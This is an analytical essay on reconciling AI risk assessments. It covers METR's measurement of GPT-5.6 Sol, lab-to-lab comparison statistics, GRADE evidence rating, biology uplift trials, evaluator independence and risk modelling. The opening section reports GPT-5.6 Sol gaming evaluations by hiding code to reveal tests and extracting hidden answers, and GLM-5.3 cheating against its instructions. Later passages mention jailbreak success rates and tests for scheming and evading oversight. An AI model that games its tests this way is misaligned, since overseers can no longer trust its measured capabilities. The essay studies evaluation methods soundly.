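GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what happens to such runs:

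| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes the result depend on how well METR detects cheating, and a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for finding loopholes, and the resulting 270 hours is beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how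 often a model cheats, so another assessor might find a different rate.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art.

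This is a reasonable way to judge a threshold well above what existing models can do. But the judgment doesn't rest on the time horizon, so it would be a mistake to record "11.3 hours" as the evidence for it. The judgment's actual basis has two weak points. The company under assessment supplied some of the scores, and a long-term trend is a poor guide to whether a new model has departed from it. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

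Other assessors face the same problem. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. If two assessors score such runs by different rules, their results aren't comparable. Publishing the result under each rule, as METR did, lets readers compare results scored the same way.

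### How laboratories check one another

Laboratories that test blood, steel or drinking water have a routine for finding out whether their measurements agree. An organizer sends each laboratory a portion of the same sample, or passes one object from laboratory to laboratory. Each measures it without seeing the others' results, and reports a value *x* with an uncertainty *U*, usually the half-width of a 95% interval. The organizer compares each result with a reference value, which may come from a national measurement institute. Two results can be compared in the same way:

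E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

If E lies between −1 and 1, the results agree within their stated uncertainties. Outside that range, at least one laboratory has probably made an error, understated its uncertainty or measured something else. The score assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. A laboratory can also easily pass by claiming a large uncertainty. For example, an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours would be consistent with almost any other result.

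Open-weight models are already good shared samples for AI assessors, though a copy can behave differently depending on how the assessor runs it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed format, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up before trusting its own results.

A reference value is harder to find, since nobody knows a model's true ability at hacking, but researchers can create one. They have trained "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. An organizer could give assessors such a model without the password and see how much of the hidden ability each recovers. This would test their elicitation directly, although an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one a developer has overlooked.

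### Two scores for GLM-5.2

Two reports give different ExploitBench scores for the same model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's report of July 8, 2026 gives 21.4%, and the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment published on July 23 gives 24%, or 24.4% according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Calculating E requires the 95% uncertainties. CAISI's table gives the ExploitBench score as 21.4 ± 0.9 without defining the "±", but we can infer its meaning from another row, in which GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9 points. The table gives ± 2.9 for that row, so the "±" is one standard error. A 95% uncertainty is about twice as large, or about 1.8 points for ExploitBench.

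The joint assessment shows its 95% interval only in a chart. Assuming that this uncertainty is also 1.8 points,

E = (24.4 − 21.4) / √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2

The two results therefore disagree slightly more than their uncertainties allow. The verdict is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | U for each result | E |
|---|---|---|
| Someone mistakes ± 0.9 for a 95% interval | 0.9 | 2.4 |
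| ± 0.9 is one standard error | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| The true standard error is twice as large | 3.6 | 0.6 |

The last row is possible. CAISI's figure matches √(0.214 × 0.786/1,968), where 1,968 is 41 tasks × 16 milestones × 3 runs, and the same formula reproduces the uncertainties for the other three models with ExploitBench scores in the table. CAISI seems to have averaged three runs and treated the milestones as independent and equally likely to be reached. But a run that goes wrong early in a task misses all the later milestones, which makes the score vary more from run to run than the formula implies. On the other hand, GLM-5.2 is almost certain to reach some milestones and has almost no chance of reaching others, which makes the score vary less. Only the results of the individual runs would show which effect is larger.

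If CAISI did average its runs, the gap may come from a switch to the official ExploitBench rule between the two reports. That rule credits every milestone reached in any of the three runs, so it can never give a lower score than the average. Such a switch would have raised GLM-5.2's score without any change in the model.

Mythos Preview's scores fit this explanation. It scored 57.2% in CAISI's evaluation, while the blog post *ExploitBench – Real exploitation is a ladder* (2026) reports a public leaderboard score of 9.90 out of 16 milestones, or 62%. Both evaluations used nudges. But CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, which could also have lowered the score.

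Nudges are a less likely cause of GLM-5.2's rise. CAISI used them when it got the lower score, and Lee and Brumley found that an earlier version, GLM 5.1, reached more of the early milestones with nudges than without, so turning them off should have lowered the score. Chance and differences in how the institutes ran the model remain possible causes. CAISI could settle the main question without new tests by scoring its July runs under both rules.

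Until then, comparing scores from the same report is safer. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points in the joint assessment, but the lead would be 10.8 points if GLM-5.2's score were taken from CAISI's earlier report.

### Reading error bars

Error bars that look alike can mean different things, even within one document. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report uses standard errors in its charts of individual capability benchmarks and 95% intervals in its charts of capability over time. The joint assessment uses 95% intervals for ExploitBench. Because a 95% interval is about twice as wide as a standard error bar, a reader comparing the two ExploitBench charts could wrongly conclude that the joint assessment's later test was half as precise.

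The difference also matters when checking whether bars overlap. If two bars of equal length each show one standard error and just touch, chance alone would separate the estimates at least that far about one time in six. For 95% intervals that just touch, the probability is less than one in 100. So a gap between two standard-error bars is weak evidence of a real difference, while two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real.

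Error bars can also measure different kinds of uncertainty. According to Executive Gov, guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The calculation for GLM-5.2 needs only the uncertainty for a fixed set, because both tests used the same 41 flaws. Predicting how GLM-5.2 would do on flaws in a hospital's software requires the uncertainty for the broader population, which is usually larger because another 41 flaws might be easier or harder. Even that covers only flaws similar to those in the test, all of which are in one component of the Chrome browser.

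### Joint tests by institutes and companies

The international network of AI institutes has held several joint testing exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and whether its answers stuck to a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques hosts use to make a model run more efficiently. CAISI's later check of its compressed copy of GLM-5.2 guards against changes caused by such techniques.

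Singapore led the next exercise, which tested two open-weight models on more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Both humans and a language model graded the answers, and the language model was more reliable in some languages than in others. If a Kenyan and a French institute use the same automated grader, a difference between their scores may therefore come from the grader.

A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to find problems with their methods, not to compare results. The exercises have therefore been more useful for choosing test settings than for showing how closely two institutes' results agree when they use the same settings.

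In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for false statements, resistance to jailbreaks, obedience to the right instructions, and scheming. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight.

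The contrast was clearest in OpenAI's tests of false statements, where the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which behavior is better depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one model gets 25 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong and declines the rest, while another gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The second scores higher if only correct answers count, but the first scores higher, by 20 to 10, if the rule subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

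OpenAI cautioned that each company knew its own models better and had better access to them, which made exact comparisons difficult. The exchange also didn't produce two independent measurements of the same thing, because each company ran its own tests on the other's models. It could show how Claude did on OpenAI's tests, but not whether Anthropic would have got the same scores by running those tests itself.

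GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, was a good candidate for a direct comparison because at least five organizations, including Z.ai, CAISI and Irregular, had tested it by the end of October. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic could get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, give a similar ratio, though the scores behind the two ratios may still differ. If all the organizations had first run one common test with the same settings, their results would have been directly comparable, and each could still have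 gone on to study its own questions.

### Common experiments in climate science

Climate scientists have organized comparisons of this kind since 1995, when the World Climate Research Programme started its Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Dozens of research groups run the same experiments on their own climate models and publish the output in a common format. One experiment quadruples the carbon dioxide in the air at once, and another raises it by 1% a year. Because the experiments are the same, differences in the results must come mostly from the models.

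In the project's sixth round, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in the previous round. Because the models had run common experiments, researchers could trace much of the wider spread to the way the newer models simulate clouds. AI assessors who study the same AI model with different methods could also run common experiments. If they all use the same tasks, budget and scoring rule, any remaining gap between their results must come from something else, such as how they run the model.

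Assessments that agree under a common protocol can still share the same error. Many climate models share code and assumptions, and several generations of them have made a band of rain south of the equator in the Pacific much too strong. Scientists know about this error because they can measure the rain. AI assessors can rarely observe the harm they are trying to predict, so a mistake they all make could go unnoticed for longer.

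In ExploitBench, for example, GPT-5.5 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws in Lee and Brumley's standard set-up. Ten institutes using that set-up would probably have agreed on zero. But when Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it succeeded on one flaw, at about a fifth of the average cost per run. One success is not much, but it shows that the model could do more than it did in the standard set-up.

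Assessors can check whether their measurements are comparable by testing in two rounds. In the first, they all use identical settings to see whether they can reproduce one another's results. A gap between their scores in this round points to an error or an unrecorded difference in set-up. In the second, each uses the scaffold, prompts and budget that it thinks will get the most out of the model, so a gap may only mean that one assessor is better at elicitation. They should therefore report the two sets of scores separately. For a question about what an attacker could do, the highest valid score from the second round is more informative than the average.

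## Grading the evidence behind each judgment

Ten institutes could agree exactly on how many virology questions Larch answers correctly, but their score, though reliable, would be weak evidence of danger because it would reveal little about whether Larch would help a beginner in a laboratory. Doctors face the same problem when they know that a drug lowers cholesterol but not whether it prevents heart attacks. To judge how far evidence supports a conclusion, many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that an international working group has refined since the early 2000s.

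### How GRADE works

Raters assess each outcome, such as deaths or pain, separately and rate all the studies of that outcome together. *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. Randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, start at high certainty. Observational studies start at low certainty, because patients who chose a treatment may already have differed from those who didn't.

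Five problems can lower the rating, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is severe:

- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for instance by letting people who knew which patients got the drug judge their recovery.
- **Inconsistency:** studies of the same question give different answers, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatment, comparator or outcome in the studies differ from those in the question.
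- **Imprecision:** the studies had few participants or few events, so the margin of error is wide.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or sponsors may have kept unwelcome results to themselves.

Three features can raise the rating, mainly for observational studies. The effect may be very large, it may grow with the dose, or the known biases may all make it look smaller than it is, as when the patients who took a drug were sicker than the rest and still did better. The final rating is the raters' level of confidence that the estimate is close to the truth, which can be high, moderate, low or very low.

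The starting level of certainty also depends on the question. The review *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* starts studies of a screening tool's accuracy at high certainty even though they aren't randomized, because checking a tool's answers against the truth doesn't require a control group. Likewise, a benchmark that provides strong evidence of what a model knows can be weak evidence of what people can do with it.

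### How far raters agree

Researchers measure agreement between two raters with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of items on which the raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4.

Hartling and colleagues had two experienced raters independently grade the evidence in each of three medical reviews, which covered 48, 66 and 75 studies. Kappa is undefined when a rater gives every item the same rating, so some entries below give percentage agreement instead.

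| | Infant lung infections | Shoulder tendon tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Some of this disagreement was avoidable. The raters found precision hard to judge unless someone had decided beforehand how large an effect would matter. They also used the lowest ratings differently, with some rating any outcome with at least one study "low" and keeping "very low" for outcomes with none.

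*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* is a little more encouraging. It summarizes several studies in which agreement on the overall rating ranged from fair (kappa 0.21 to 0.40) to substantial (0.61 to 0.80), depending partly on the raters' experience. It also cites work in which raters agreed most on imprecision and bias, while indirectness required the most judgment. Disputes about AI often concern how indirect the evidence is, so two assessors who both use GRADE may still rate the same evidence differently. They should at least decide in advance what size of effect matters and write down a reason for each level they deduct from a rating.

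### Does AI make novices better at hazardous biology?

To apply GRADE, a reconciler first has to specify the question. For example, are people with little laboratory experience more likely to succeed at the hands-on work of making a virus with the AI models of late 2026 than with the internet alone?

**Benchmarks** show that models know a great deal. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step biology tasks that also require software skills, and leading models match or exceed experts on them. Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a test in which the model works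 through a simulated laboratory. But none of these tests compares novices who have AI with novices who don't.

**Developers' own uplift studies** make that comparison on a small scale. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a trial in which people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic's figure of 1.82 for Opus 4 comes from a trial that used a different task, and without margins of error it is impossible to tell whether the two Opus 4 results really differ.

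*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a study from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. In it, 57 novices had up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems on computers. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. The design was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

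The largest laboratory trial tested hands-on skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. In the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

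The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better on some lesser measures. For example, 69% of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, although chance could explain the difference. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

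In a companion survey, biologists and people with strong forecasting records had expected more, predicting that 12% of participants would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it.

Whether the trial refutes the forecasters depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. With only nine successes, the interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25-fold improvement that the forecasters expected. The interval for the difference, calculated with a standard formula, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the 15 points they expected. Raters could therefore give the same trial a moderate rating for "AI did not add 15 points" and a low one for "AI did not double the success rate", so they need to choose the size of effect that matters before they judge precision.

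The computer study's interval for uplift starts at 2.63 and the laboratory trial's pooled interval ends at 2.62, so they don't quite overlap. GRADE raters wouldn't call this inconsistency, because they rate each outcome separately, and answering questions and doing laboratory work are different outcomes.

| Evidence | Participants | Result | Certainty about what it measured | Certainty about novices' laboratory work with late-2026 models |
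|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | No novices | Models match or beat experts | Moderate | Very low |
| Developers' uplift studies | As few as 8 | Scores 1.70 to 2.53 times as high; no gain in one laboratory study | Very low | Very low |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate | Moderate | Very low |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Gain of less than 15 points | Moderate | Low |
| Expert forecasts | Survey | Gain of 15 points | Very low | Very low |

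Another rater could reasonably rate several of these entries one level higher or lower, but a "high" anywhere in the last column would be harder to defend.

### How a sound trial becomes indirect

Hong and colleagues' trial drops one level in the last column because it tested models from mid-2025, and models have changed since then. METR counts four frontier models released while the trial was running. These changes don't affect the quality of the trial's randomization or blinding.

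The change matters because some of the failures came from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The analysis covers a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer before starting the bench work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore be 41% (12 of 29) rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

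Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind these failures, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. Their 41% may be too high for novices in general, since the 29 who got the planning right could also have been the most capable at the bench. They also tested the newer models' advice without having novices act on it, so their analysis can't replace a new trial, but it does suggest that the old result is now too low. GRADE's four levels don't show the direction of a likely error, so a reconciler should add it in words, as in "low certainty, probably an underestimate".

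METR proposes new trials about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks for the models released in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than cost, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

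### Burdens of proof

Two assessors can agree on every rating and still reach opposite judgments because they disagree about what has to be proved. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped with a typical task at 85.5%. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their interval also implies a probability of about 13% that AI at least doubled the success rate. Suppose one assessor calls for safeguards unless the chance of a doubling is below 5%, and another calls for them only when the chance of any help exceeds 95%. On this evidence, only the first would call for safeguards.

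The probability of danger at which an assessor calls for safeguards reflects the consequences of being wrong. If safeguards cost C and going without them when the model is dangerous causes a loss of L, an assessor who wants the lowest expected cost should call for safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds C/L. A cutoff of 5% therefore implies that the loss from missing a danger is 20 times the cost of the safeguards.

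Since 2025, developers have often chosen the more cautious burden of proof for biology. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to the decision. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

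According to METR, models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks for years, which helped companies rule out danger. That reassurance disappeared when models overtook the experts, but nobody had yet run a large trial to test whether models helped novices. An assessor who needs proof of safety would add safeguards at that point, whereas one who needs proof of harm would wait. The waiting assessor could later cite Hong and colleagues' trial as support. But that trial doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI made a mistake, because its results leave a real chance of substantial uplift, and it came out months after the companies had to decide.

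Timing also favors a cautious burden of proof. METR points out that classifiers for dangerous requests probably take months to build, so a company that starts building them only after a trial finds danger will not have them ready. METR accepts some extra risk between trials if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later, which is impossible after an open-weight release.

A developer can shift the burden of proof by choosing what to compare its model with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned a virus reconstruction using either Kimi K3 or an early version of Reflection's model, Beam. Experts scored the plans on 14 points, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection says the study was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would have shown only how Beam compared with Kimi K3, which is a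 narrower question than the other trials answered. If Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, Reflection could argue that releasing it adds little risk, even if both models helped a great deal.

A reconciler should add to each assessor's record which claim they think needs proof and how much doubt they will tolerate. Developers rarely include this in their reports, so the reconciler will usually have to ask them.

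### Independence as a source of bias

An assessor's ties to a developer can bias the testing and keep unwelcome findings from being published, both of which are on GRADE's list of problems.

Developers that test their own models have the closest ties to them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Those staff know the work better than any outsider, but they have an interest in the answer, and 16 is a small sample.

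Outside assessors can also depend on developers. METR uses access and tokens that AI companies provide, and its work would be harder if a company withdrew them. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders of Hong and colleagues' trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so a rater should record the tie but needn't lower the rating for it.

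Control over publication deserves more weight. OpenAI approved METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

A developer's right to block an evaluator's warnings makes silence less reassuring, even if the developer never uses it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Larch is dangerous, and an evaluator would notice the danger 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator is free to publish, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If the developer would block half of all warnings, it lowers the chance only to 12%. A published warning is still just as credible, since the developer had every reason to block it. Raters should therefore lower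 the certainty of a reassuring report that the developer could have blocked, but not the certainty of an alarming one.

Developers announced new terms for independent evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and that Anthropic is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

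OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

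| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or published | June 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Access | The model and its raw reasoning | Similar to an employee's, for six people | On site, within an agreed scope |
| Developer's power over the text | Approval, with a legal right to block some conclusions | No veto; can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
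| What the assessor can disclose about limits | METR published a note on the terms | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the first major report under Anthropic's terms. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers, states that the companies redacted nothing important beyond what the report notes.

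Deeper access can make an assessment better informed and harder to check. Readers of the November report know what METR concluded but can't retrace most of its reasoning, so for them the report is closer to expert testimony than to a published study. The right to disclose redactions is still valuable, because it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much an outside audit can establish. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

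- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, requires less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
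- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The proposal also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Audit conclusions would carry conditions and lapse when these no longer hold. Uplift trials could follow a similar rule, with a result lapsing when a new model clearly outperforms the tested ones on the skills that held participants back.

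Assurance levels can't replace GRADE, since they rate how far to trust a report, while GRADE rates how far the evidence supports the conclusion. A reconciler needs to know both. An AAL-4 audit could prove that a company had honestly reported an eight-person study, but the study would still be too small to show much. Some of the proposal's many authors also have a stake in it, since they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted it.

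### Can GRADE handle catastrophes?

GRADE comes from a field where trials are possible, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. A critic could say that GRADE will therefore always rate evidence on the worst dangers as very low, and that careless readers will take the low rating as reassurance. Arguments from mechanism and experience would count for almost nothing. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make such an argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They say that inexperience offers little protection against biological misuse because the simplest route needs only basic skills.

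The critic is right about the careless readers. "Very low certainty" means the estimate may be far from the truth in either direction, so the rating shouldn't reassure anyone. But panels using GRADE can still act on weak evidence. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that they use a separate process to turn certainty ratings into recommendations. It also notes that raters may turn to indirect evidence of higher certainty when direct evidence is missing or weak, and trials with harmless stand-ins are evidence of that kind.

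People can also test parts of expert arguments. The planners of the 2025 trial expected novices to struggle with growing cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of those without AI succeeded. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic techniques. But experts greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the trial's central tasks. Experts seem better at identifying which steps matter than at predicting how often people will complete them.

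If a risk depends on a chain of steps that must all succeed, a reconciler can rate the evidence for each step separately and mark the steps that rest on expert judgment alone. Some steps will never have a trial because it would be dangerous. Separate ratings are more useful than a single "very low" for the whole chain because they show which steps someone could still test safely.

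## Combining estimates without hiding disagreement

A policymaker who receives five estimates of the same danger will usually ask for one number. Statisticians have good methods for combining estimates, but these methods assume that the estimates measure the same quantity. If they don't, the combined number doesn't measure any specific risk, and the policymaker can't tell from it how far apart the assessors were.

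### What a pooled mean leaves out

Medical researchers combine studies by *meta-analysis*. Suppose five institutes each test how much Larch raises novices' success rate in practice break-ins. They find gains of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 percentage points, each with a standard error *s* of 2 points. The pooled estimate is a weighted mean of the results *x*:

m = Σwx / Σw, where w = 1/s²

A trial with half the standard error gets four times the weight. These five have equal weights, so the mean is 10.

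The next step is to check whether chance could explain the spread. The quantity Q = Σw(x − m)² adds up the squared distances from the mean, measured in standard errors. If all *k* trials had the same true effect, Q would be about k − 1, or 4. It is 22.5. The statistic I² gives the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 18.5 / 22.5 = 82%

Larch's true effect therefore seems to differ from trial to trial, perhaps because the institutes recruited different people or used different scaffolds. A 95% interval for the mean that allows for this runs from about 6 to 14 points. Readers often take it for the range in which the next result should fall, but that requires a *prediction interval*:

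m ± t√(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects (the observed variance of 22.5 minus the 4 expected from chance), SE is the standard error of the mean (2.1), and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer trials (3.18 for five). The prediction interval runs from −5 to 25 points, so the next group of novices might get no help from Larch, or more than twice the average benefit.

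The formulas will also produce an average for studies that are too different to combine. Pooling Zhang and colleagues' 4.16-fold uplift on computer-based biology problems with Hong and colleagues' 1.42-fold uplift in the laboratory, on a logarithmic scale, gives a 2.8-fold uplift, with an I² of 86%. This average is too low for the computer-based problems and too high for the laboratory, and it describes no other task. It is better to report each figure with its task.

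A low I² doesn't prove that studies should be combined, since small studies have such wide margins of error that chance can explain almost any difference between them. Before calculating a mean, analysts have to determine from the studies' records whether they addressed the same question.

### Comparing the inputs of a risk model

Assessors who estimate harm can compare their reasoning as well as their totals if they use a quantitative risk model. For cyberattacks, such a model typically multiplies four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The company and the institute might fill in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms like this:

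| Input | Company | Institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs using Larch | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $2 million | 2 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$10 million** | **$120 million** | **12** |

The totals differ twelvefold, although the assessors differ by at most a factor of two on each input. They can look for evidence on each input, such as police records for the number of attempts and insurance claims for the damage. Comparing inputs would also reveal when two assessors' totals agree only because their errors cancel out.

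Two assessors could agree completely about AI and still produce harm estimates that differ thirtyfold because they start from different figures for annual cybercrime damage. Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion, an estimate based on surveys of victims and on security spending. The losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues regard as a lower bound, since many victims never report a crime. Scaling their estimate down to the FBI figure would cut the harm they attribute to a model like Mythos Preview from $67.9 billion to a little over $2 billion.

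In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a model with these four inputs for each of nine types of attack. They broke down the chance of success by the steps an attacker must complete, and estimated each input for attackers without AI. They then asked how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two hacking benchmarks.

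The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

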